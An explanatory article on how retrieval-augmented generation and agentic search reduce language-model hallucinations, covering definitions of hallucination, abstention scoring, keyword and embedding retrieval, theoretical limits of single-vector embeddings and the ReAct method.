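# Retrieval and tool use as remedies for factual errors in language models, and the limits of the context window

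## Factual errors, memory and the case for outside knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is false, and the false statements sound as confident as the true ones. Retrieval and tool use are meant to reduce these errors by bringing in facts from outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages that match the user's question and adds them to the model's input. In tool use, the model selects what to look up and writes requests to outside programs such as search engines. Both methods are limited by how much text a model can take into account at once.

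### One question, answered three ways

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the models searched the web, so each answered from memory.

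A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. To answer, it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a text w₁w₂…wₙ is the product of the terms p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁), one for each token. These probabilities are determined by the model's weights, or parameters, which training adjusts over an enormous collection of text so that the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. The model's memory, in the sense used here, is what the weights retain from that text.

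A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. The weights contain no list of dissertations to look up, and a title that rarely appeared in the training text may be impossible to recover from them. Parametric knowledge also stops at the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends.

In the simplest form of RAG, a search program would first find the dissertation's entry in a library catalogue and place it above the question. The prompt, meaning everything the model receives before it starts to answer, would then contain the correct title. The model's weights would be unchanged, but because every next-token probability depends on the text so far, the true title would become a far more likely continuation than an invented one.

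In the remaining case, the model receives only the question, without a prepared passage. It writes a tool call, which is a request to an outside program. For example, it might request a web search for "Adam Kalai PhD thesis". The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. If the results include the catalogue entry, the model can answer. If they include only a list of Kalai's later papers, it can write another request.

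The question, passages, search results and answer must all fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the previous two. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two sentences that begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". A trigram model sees only "out of", so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it errs at least half the time across the two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, or roughly 1,500 A4 pages, according to *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. A catalogue entry would take up almost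 none of that window, but a shelf of dissertations would not fit.

### False, or unsupported

An answer that cites a source can be false, or the source can fail to support it, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a catalogue misprints the date of a 2001 dissertation as 2002. A model that reads the entry and answers "2002" has reproduced its source correctly, but the answer is false. If the entry instead gives the title but no year, a model that answers "2001, according to the catalogue" has the right year, but the entry does not support the answer.

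The word "hallucination" covers both failures, but researchers disagree about which one it should describe. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define them as output that is inconsistent with the model's training text or with the input it received. They treat whether the output is true of the world as a separate matter, which they call factuality. They illustrate the difference with questions about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training text ended in 2023 would name Tokyo, which is consistent with that text but has been false since the Paris Games of 2024, so the answer is a hallucination only under OpenAI's definition.

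The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what a measurement can show. An evaluator needs a trustworthy record of the facts to test whether an answer is true, but needs only the sources to test its groundedness, the degree to which the sources a model received or cites support what it wrote. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests groundedness by requiring models to cite a source for each factual claim, then fetching the full source and comparing it with the claim. In one case, a model stated that SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the citation was accurate, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. The claim was therefore both false and unsupported, and checking only that the cited paper existed would not have caught the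 error.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. "I don't know the title" would have been a better reply to the dissertation question than any of the three that the models gave. Abstaining is the only good reply to some questions, such as those about things that do not exist. When Bang and colleagues asked models about invented animals and products, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, treated them as real in 42% of cases.

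A model can make fewer errors without knowing any more if it declines to answer more questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* therefore counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions for their 2026 paper. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, though it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers.

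The researchers then added an instruction to each question saying that abstaining would earn nothing, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5%, while its correct answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong ones to 76.7%. The model had the same weights in both runs. For every hundred questions, it gave about 62 more answers, of which about 6 were right and 56 wrong.

A low error rate can mislead too. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most models had seen those pages in training. Of the questions each model answered, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 27% wrong and GPT-4o got 45% wrong. But Llama refused to answer 57% of the questions and got only 32% of the whole set right, while GPT-4o refused 4% and got 53% right. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

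Published "hallucination rates" also divide by different things. OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA are wrong answers as a share of all questions. The rate in *HalluLens* is wrong answers as a share of the questions a model attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind a knowledge test that Artificial Analysis runs, takes only the questions to which a model does not know the answer, and reports how often it guesses wrongly instead of abstaining. Applied to the same SimpleQA results, the three methods give very different numbers:

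| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 21% | 77% |
| questions attempted | 57% | 79% |
| questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

A model can know a great deal and still be poor at recognizing where its knowledge ends. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that when the model lacked the answer, it guessed more often than it abstained. This rate is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are false. The same model had the second-highest share of questions answered correctly, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

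### The argument for looking things up

If a model errs because its memory is incomplete, the obvious remedy is to supply what is missing. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* that parametric knowledge falls short on recent events, specialist subjects and private documents because the training text is static, and that retrieval can supply this material when someone asks a question. There is good evidence that retrieval works on simple questions. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search, which is close to the highest score anyone could expect because about 3% of the test's items are faulty.

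On harder questions, web search greatly reduces errors but still leaves many. *HALLUHARD* tests models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it.

The explanation has to lie somewhere between the question and the final answer. For looking things up to correct an error, five conditions must hold:

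1. The error comes from a fact the model lacks. The dissertation title is such a fact. The number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is not: in ten trials by Kalai and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, with the word right there in the question.
2. A search returns text that settles the question. The catalogue entry does. A list of Kalai's later papers does not, however well it matches the name.
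3. The model can use that text at the length supplied. Finding the title in a single entry is a different task from finding it among a thousand pages of search results, even when all of them fit into the context window.
4. The answer matches the text. The claim about SimpleQA failed here, since the cited paper contradicted it.
5. The text is true. Wang and colleagues point out that even PubMed, a database that medical researchers rely on, contains fraudulent publications.

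If the retrieved text settles the question, the text is true and the answer matches it, then the answer is true. The match is more than luck because the model can use the text. The error must also come from a missing fact. Otherwise the search has nothing to repair, because either the model would have answered correctly from memory or the trouble lies in counting or reasoning, where another document may not help.

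Since all the conditions must hold together, small weaknesses add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the model lacks the fact and that each of the other four conditions holds independently in 90% of cases. All four then hold in 0.9⁴ of cases, or about 66%. The model may guess correctly in some of the remaining cases, but a system that does well at every step can still fail on up to about a third of its questions.

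The model should therefore abstain when a condition fails. How readily it should do so depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues use a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, gives 0 for abstaining and deducts L points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. A 50% threshold may be acceptable for a dissertation title in casual conversation, but a drug dose calls for a much higher one.

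The rule depends on the model's estimate of p being sound, and failures of some of the five conditions are easier to notice than others. An empty search result is obvious, but a false passage that neatly answers the question is hard to detect because the text looks relevant, the answer matches it, and nothing in the prompt gives the model a reason to lower its estimate.

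## How retrieval finds passages and gives them to the model

A retrieval system prepares its collection of documents before anyone asks a question. Even if the collection contains the answer, it can get lost at any step between the original document and the prompt.

### From documents to a prompt

The system first splits each document into short passages, or chunks. *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose et al., 2025) gives a typical length of 200 to 512 tokens. Neighbouring passages often overlap, so a fact at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. A short passage takes up little of the prompt, but it may include the year of a dissertation without its author's name. A long passage is more likely to contain the whole answer, but the other material in it is also more likely to obscure that answer.

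The system then builds an index. For keyword search, the index records which passages contain each word. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still widely used, scores a passage by adding up a weight for each query word it contains. Rare words have larger weights than common ones. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and long passages are penalized because they are more likely to contain query words by chance.

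Embeddings can help find passages that share no words with the question. An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Training moves the vectors of questions closer to those of passages that answer them. The retriever, the component that ranks passages, converts each new question in the same way and computes the inner product q·d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … with each passage's vector. If all vectors have length 1, this score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Comparing a question with millions of vectors is slow, so most systems use an approximate index that checks only the most promising ones and occasionally misses the best match.

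Suppose that a library has 10,000 passages and someone searches for "Kalai dissertation year". Three of the passages are:

- A: "Kalai, Adam. PhD thesis, 2001."
- B: "Enter the year of your dissertation on the form."
- C: "Papers by Adam Kalai, sorted by year."

Only A answers the question. In BM25, a word's weight is roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If 20 passages contain "Kalai", 200 contain "dissertation" and 2,500 contain "year", the weights are 6.2, 3.9 and 1.4. For a passage of average length in which no word occurs twice, the score is the sum of the weights of the query words it contains. C scores 7.6, A scores 6.2 and B scores 5.3. A, the catalogue entry, scores lower than C, the list of papers, because it says "thesis" where the query says "dissertation".

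Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the calculation. Let the query be (0.6, 0.8), A (0.8, 0.6), B (0, 1) and C (1, 0). The score of A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while B scores 0.80 and C 0.60. A now comes first, but B, the form, ranks above C, the list of papers.

Hybrid search combines both rankings. Their scores are on different scales, so a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only positions. A passage in position r of a list gets 1/(60 + r) points from that list. Passage A, second in one list and first in the other, gets 1/62 + 1/61, or 0.0325, which puts it narrowly ahead. A reranker can then widen the gap. Rerankers are usually cross-encoders, neural networks that process the question and one passage together, so the words of each can affect how the network interprets the other. This is more accurate than comparing two vectors computed separately, but too slow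 for a whole collection, so the reranker scores only a shortlist. Kartal and colleagues describe shortlists of 20 to 100 passages.

| Passage | Keyword score | Embedding score | Combined score | Reranker score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: catalogue entry | 6.2 | 0.96 | 0.0325 | 0.95 |
| B: form | 5.3 | 0.80 | 0.0320 | 0.05 |
| C: list of papers | 7.6 | 0.60 | 0.0323 | 0.15 |

The selected passages reach the model as ordinary text. In *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), GPT-5 receives a prompt that begins with an instruction to answer from the context below, or to state that the answer cannot be determined if the context is insufficient. The prompt then lists five passages, in the order they appear in the source document, followed by the question.

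Many systems also rewrite the question before searching. "What about his patents?" makes sense in a conversation but gives a search engine no name to match, so a language model first turns it into a self-contained question. In another technique, a language model invents a short passage that might answer the question, and the system searches with the embedding of that passage. The invented passage may get details wrong, but it often resembles the real passage more closely than a brief question does.

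### The original formulation

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from a system that differed from today's in an important way. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, made retrieval part of the probability of an answer. If x is the question, y an answer and z₁, z₂, … the retrieved passages, then

p(y | x) ≈ Σⱼ p(zⱼ | x) × p(y | x, zⱼ)

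Here p(zⱼ | x) is the probability that the retriever assigns to passage zⱼ. The generator, the model that writes the answer, assigns the answer probability p(y | x, zⱼ) when its input is the question plus that one passage. The formula is approximate because it sums over only the top few passages. The retrieval probability is proportional to exp(q·d), so it rises steeply with the embedding score.

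With the toy vectors above, the retrieval probabilities are 0.39 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.27 for C. If the generator gives "2001" a probability of 0.9 with A in its input and 0.05 with B or C, the answer's probability is 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.05, or about 0.38. A ranks first, but B and C together hold about 60% of the weight and lower the result. Longer vectors would spread the scores further apart and put more of the weight on A.

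Lewis and colleagues built two versions. RAG-Sequence uses the same passage for the entire answer and then adds up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σⱼ p(zⱼ | x) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, zⱼ, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token adds up over the passages at every token yᵢ, so each token can draw on a different passage:

p(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σⱼ p(zⱼ | x) p(yᵢ | x, zⱼ, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The order of the sum and the product matters when an answer needs facts from two places. For example, an answer might have two tokens, with two passages each retrieved with probability 0.5. One passage gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other reverses these. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, because neither passage supports both tokens. RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Lewis and colleagues observed their system drawing on two passages when it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway that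 named two novels. It relied mainly on one passage when it began the title "The Sun Also Rises" and on another when it began "A Farewell to Arms". After the first token of each title, it favored that passage less, apparently because the generator could complete the titles from its parameters.

Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the generator together on question-answer pairs, without labels showing which passage to retrieve. When a passage made the right answer more probable, training changed how the system converted questions into vectors so that the passage would rank higher. The researchers kept the vectors of the passages fixed because updating them during training would have taken a lot of computation. There were 21 million passages, each a 100-word section of Wikipedia.

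Designers now usually paste all the retrieved passages into one prompt and leave the language model unchanged. The retrieval scores determine which passages get in, but the prompt doesn't include the scores, so A and C appear as plain text without their 0.39 and 0.27. The model can combine facts from several passages because it processes them together, but it must also work out which ones to ignore. The retriever doesn't get better at finding passages that lead to correct answers unless the designers train it separately. The advantage of this approach is that designers can replace the model, the retriever or the collection without retraining the others.

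### What the early experiments found

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues tested how replacing their system's document collection changed its answers. They chose 82 government posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With a Wikipedia copy from the matching year, it answered about 70% correctly. With the 2018 copy it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 copy it named 4% of the 2018 leaders. The answers followed the text in the index, so updating the index can correct them, but an outdated index can cause errors.

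The RAG system also did well against models that answered from memory. On Natural Questions, a test made from real search queries, it got 44.5% right using BART, a generator with 400 million parameters, while T5-11B, with 11 billion, got 34.5%. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of questions right by relying on memory.

Lewis and colleagues had BART write clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with and without retrieval, and asked people which clue in each of 452 pairs was more factual. The evaluators chose the clue written with retrieval (RAG) in 42.7% of pairs and the one from BART alone in 7.1%. They judged both good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and reached no majority in the rest. Retrieval helped, but these figures are not error rates, because the clue judged more factual could still contain a mistake.

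In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) also started from BART and had it chat about topics absent from its conversation training. Researchers from their own lab judged 100 replies per system, marking a reply as a hallucination if any part of it was factually incorrect. The hallucination rate was 68.2% without retrieval and between 7.9% and 21.5% with it, depending on the design. In one exchange about the French footballer Thierry Henry, plain BART replied that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. The version with retrieval gave the correct year, 1977.

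With 100 replies per system, small differences between the designs mean little, but a drop from 68% to about 20% or less is too large to be chance. The improvement may not carry over fully to current models, because BART contained very little knowledge by today's standards and retrieval had more room to help. The best design hallucinated in 7.9% of replies with five passages and in 19.8% with 25, which anticipated later work on how much text to include.

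### Text that search fails to find

A search can fail even when the answer is in the collection. The question and the passage may use different words for the same thing, such as "thesis" and "dissertation". Embeddings help with synonyms, but *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf embedding retrievers systematically miss certain people, places and other named things, and that a simple classifier can predict which ones. For questions that require reasoning, similarity may be the wrong criterion. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking how architecture would evolve if gravity were ten times stronger. A search is likely to return passages on ordinary gravity, because they closely match the words of the question, and to miss speculative writing on engineering.

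Retrieval can also fail when an answer depends on facts in different passages. Suppose someone asks in which city Kalai earned his doctorate. One passage names the university and another gives its location, but the second does not mention Kalai and looks nothing like the question. The search would easily find it if the query contained the university's name, which has to come from the first passage. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that a system that searches once, before any reasoning, cannot make that connection. Retrieving more passages may not help, because the missing one can rank thousands of places down. The natural remedy is to let the model choose further searches.

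### A limit on what one vector can return

Better training might overcome both of these problems, but *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) describes a limit that training cannot remove. If each text gets a single vector of d numbers, a large enough collection will contain sets of documents that no query can return together.

To prove this, let n documents and all queries be vectors of length 1. A query returns a set of k documents with margin γ if each document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Suppose every set of k documents has such a query, and take two different sets, S with query u and T with query w. Some document a is in S but not in T, and some document b is in T but not in S. So u scores a above b by at least 2γ, and w scores b above a by at least 2γ. Adding the two inequalities gives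 (u − w)·(a − b) ≥ 4γ. Because a and b have length 1, a − b has length at most 2, so u and w are at least 2γ apart.

This holds for every pair of sets, so each set needs its own query vector at a distance from all the others. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Since volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of them fit. The number of possible sets, written C(n, k), cannot be larger than that, which means

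d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Weller and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which they consider about normal in practice. A collection of 100 documents has 4,950 pairs, and ln 4,950 / ln 11 is about 3.5, so the vectors need at least four numbers. For a million documents, the minimum is 12 numbers if queries must be able to return every pair, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses vectors with fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The minimum depends much more on the size of the sets than on the size of the collection. A question that one or two passages can answer is far from the limit, but a request for all the documents that meet some unusual combination of criteria might come close to it.

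### The LIMIT test and the replies to it

Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT to see whether real embedding models have trouble. It has 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, such as "Jon likes apples", and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two correct documents, drawn from a pool of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair.

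On the full test of 50,000 documents, most leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their first 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. With only 46 documents to search, the best embedding model still found fewer than 60% of the correct ones when it could return only two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, answered all 1,000 questions correctly with those 46 documents in its prompt.

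The mathematical limit alone does not explain this result. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to suit the 46-document test, instead of producing them from text, 12 numbers per vector were enough, yet models with thousands of numbers per vector failed. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, also conclude that dimension alone cannot explain the failures. They point to an older theorem that 2k + 1 numbers per vector are enough to retrieve any k documents (five numbers for any pair) from a collection of any size, provided that even the smallest gap in scores counts.

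Such tiny gaps would be useless in practice, because the slightest change in wording could reverse the ranking. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the number of numbers each vector needs for the widest possible gap grows in proportion to k ln(n/k). Making the collection a thousand times larger therefore adds a fixed amount to the requirement instead of multiplying it. Weller and colleagues had also fitted vectors directly to ever more documents and extrapolated, estimating that 4,096 numbers per vector stop being enough for all pairs at about 250 million documents. Bangachev and colleagues found that a different training objective succeeds with far fewer numbers, so the estimate partly reflects the method of fitting.

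If the vectors have enough capacity, the problem must be how models use it. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested this on 20 datasets. They kept each model's document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to find the best query vector they could for each question. These ideal query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents on nearly all the datasets, while the models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. Extra training did not eliminate the difference. After training on LIMIT questions, one model answered those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new questions, even though it had seen all those documents in training. The ideal query vectors show only that good vectors exist, since finding them required the correct answers. Wikum and colleagues also built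 an artificial task in which a small network could retrieve perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need an exponential number of steps to beat chance.

*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) gives more weight to dimension. It manually analyzed 500 failed product searches and attributed 40.2% of them to vectors with too few numbers. It also found that hard queries needed 256 numbers, while easy ones needed 32. But cutting numbers off a trained model's vectors shows how many that model uses, and better training might fit the same information into fewer. The evidence so far suggests that the bound itself is unlikely to matter soon for most factual questions, and that the failures LIMIT exposed, though real, come mainly from what embedding models learn.

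Several remedies exist, each with a weakness. Keyword search in effect gives every word in the vocabulary its own dimension, which explains its success on LIMIT, but it depends on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for an embedding model from the Qwen3 family. Multi-vector models keep one vector per token and add up the best match for each token of the question. In a study by Wikum and colleagues, one such model found 99.8% of the correct documents for new LIMIT questions after training, but it needed a much larger index. A reranker is good at scoring each candidate but cannot restore a passage that the first search left out, so if only 20% of the correct documents are among the first 100 results, reranking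 those 100 cannot find more than that 20%.

The case for combining keyword search with embeddings is therefore strong, though matching exact text may be enough for some material. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) asked models 116 questions about long conversation histories and let them run their own searches. The models generally answered more questions correctly when they searched for exact strings than when they searched by embeddings, though their scores also depended heavily on the software around the model.

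### Which components matter most

Elaborate combinations of these components often gain little over a basic pipeline. Kartal and colleagues searched 46,080 possible designs by testing about 100 for each of six subjects, and the best ones beat a basic pipeline by 3.8% on average.

Routine choices, such as how to split documents, can matter more than new components. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), the splitting method changed a standard score for ranking quality by as much as 36% across 20 configurations, more than most other factors did. A small reranker from 2019 beat all four recent ones. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) found that, at a scientific facility, the share of essential facts recovered depended mainly on the quality of retrieval and reranking, although it tested reranking by comparing a working reranker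 with a degraded substitute. In *EGT-KG* (2026), rewriting the query and reranking together consistently improved answers, but reranking alone raised or lowered scores depending on which AI model graded the answers.

The most careful of these comparisons, Chong's *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026), tested all 16 combinations of four additions to a hybrid search system. It ran 24 questions about five long official documents through each combination with two models, and another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5 against verified references. The basic system scored 3.60. Matching the question against tables of contents and loading whole sections raised the score to 3.90. Adding neighbouring passages from the same section made no difference, and splitting the question into several searches had no reliable effect.

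The largest gain came from a step after the answer, in which a model listed the information the question asked for, checked what the answer lacked, and searched again for it. This alone raised the score to 4.31, while the average time per question rose from 78 to 169 seconds. Chong concludes that verifying answers matters more than optimizing retrieval. But the check is itself partly a retrieval method, since it triggers another search that can find passages the first one missed. It improved completeness (3.30 to 4.21) about twice as much as accuracy (3.77 to 4.19), which suggests that it mostly filled gaps and corrected fewer false statements. However, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* found that answers were most faithful to their sources with such checks switched off, because a failed check could trigger a revision that discarded good evidence. In one case, the revision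 removed 14 of 15 passages.

Better ranking can make a model less likely to abstain when it should. *DeclineCraft* (2026) mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, for which a model should abstain. Adding query rewriting and reranking to hybrid search raised the average accuracy of 12 models from 70.1% to 71.4%, but lowered their rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8%. With BM25 alone, that rate was 59.4%. This may be because a better retriever finds more convincing passages for every question, including those that no passage in the collection can answer.

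## How a model reasons and acts to look things up

To find the city where Adam Kalai earned his doctorate, a model has to read the result of one search before it writes the next query. This requires software around the model, called a harness. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the harness as code that builds prompts, runs tool calls and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. The model and its harness together form an agent.

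### Thoughts as actions

The basic pattern comes from *ReAct*, short for "reasoning and acting", by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). At step t, the agent has a context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each o is an observation, such as the question or a search result, and each a is an action. The language model is the policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next action.

Without ReAct, an agent chooses its actions from a set A, such as all the searches it could run. ReAct enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. An action âₜ from L is called a thought. Its only effect is to extend the context from cₜ to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), so it changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. The longer context can still affect later actions. For example, after the thought "I still need the university's location", a query about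 the university becomes more probable.

For factual questions, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions on Wikipedia:

- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the page with that name or, if there is no such page, the names of five similar ones.
- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- finish[answer] ends the run with an answer.

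These actions are much weaker than a modern retriever. Yao and colleagues chose them so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page. An invented run on the question about Kalai might look like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find Kalai's university and then its city. | search[Adam Kalai] | Five sentences about his research |
| 2 | These do not mention his degree. It may be further down. | lookup[PhD] | A sentence saying that he received his PhD from Carnegie Mellon University |
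| 3 | Now I need the university's location. | search[Carnegie Mellon University] | A sentence placing the university in Pittsburgh |
| 4 | The answer is Pittsburgh. | finish[Pittsburgh] | None |

The name in the step 3 query comes from the observation in step 2.

Yao and colleagues wrote out a few complete runs by hand and put them in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model. The model then continued the pattern for a new question, without being trained to do so.

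### Fewer inventions, more failed searches

They tested the method on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. HotpotQA scores count only answers that match the reference wording. Current models are far stronger than PaLM-540B, so the results matter mainly for how the methods compare:

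| Method | HotpotQA (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning alone, most common answer of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Searching without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the 21 attempts as a fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The 21 attempts, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat reasoning alone by 4.6 points on FEVER. On HotpotQA, it did slightly worse than both reasoning alone and answering directly from memory.

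To find out why, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA runs by hand: 50 with correct and 50 with incorrect answers for each method. They counted a failure as a hallucination if the run contained invented facts or reasoning. Hallucinations made up 56% of failures with reasoning alone and 0% with ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. In most of the remaining failures, the answer was correct but worded differently from the reference.

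These are shares of failures, and both methods failed on a little over 70% of the questions. As a share of all questions, reasoning alone failed on roughly 40% because of invented facts and 11% because of reasoning errors. ReAct failed on roughly 34% because of reasoning errors and 17% because of useless searches. Both totals are about 51%. The samples are small, so the closeness of the match is partly luck, but search clearly replaced one kind of failure with others that were about as common. Search supplied facts that PaLM lacked, but the model also had to choose good queries and recover from bad ones, which it did poorly. One frequent error was a loop in which the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

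The exchange is still useful because a failed search is easier to notice than an invented fact. On HotpotQA, the best combination started with ReAct and, if it had not produced an answer after seven steps, used the most common answer from the 21 attempts at reasoning alone. On FEVER, the best combination started with reasoning alone and searched only if fewer than half of the attempts agreed, which served as a sign that the model's memory was unreliable.

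### Do the thoughts matter?

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argue that the benefits of ReAct don't come from alternating thoughts with actions. They tested four models on AlfWorld, a text game with household tasks such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet. When they moved all the thoughts in the example runs to the beginning, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, and both GPT-3.5 models also improved, while Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%. When they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task, GPT-4 succeeded 36.6% of the time, still above its original 23.3%.

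The choice of examples had a much larger effect. Success rates fell sharply when the examples showed a different household task from the one in the question, even though both tasks used mostly the same actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating similar examples instead of reasoning. Claude Opus fits this account poorly, since its success rate dropped from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrase.

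Verma and colleagues tested planning, not factual questions. In a household game, someone can write most of the plan in advance: find the bottle, pick it up, take it to the toilet. In a search for facts, the next query may depend on a name that nobody could have put in the plan. For such questions, the model has to alternate between actions and observations, whether or not the thoughts help. In the original experiments, adding thoughts to searching raised the score on each test by only about two points.

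The dependence on examples is a more serious problem for prompting, because users ask questions of every kind. Yao and colleagues had already avoided it by training smaller models on 3,000 ReAct runs that ended in correct answers. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter version.

### Training a model to search

Training on finished runs requires good examples, which are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model generate its own runs and rewarding those that succeed. According to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), rewards based only on the final outcome can be enough for a model to learn complex search behaviour.

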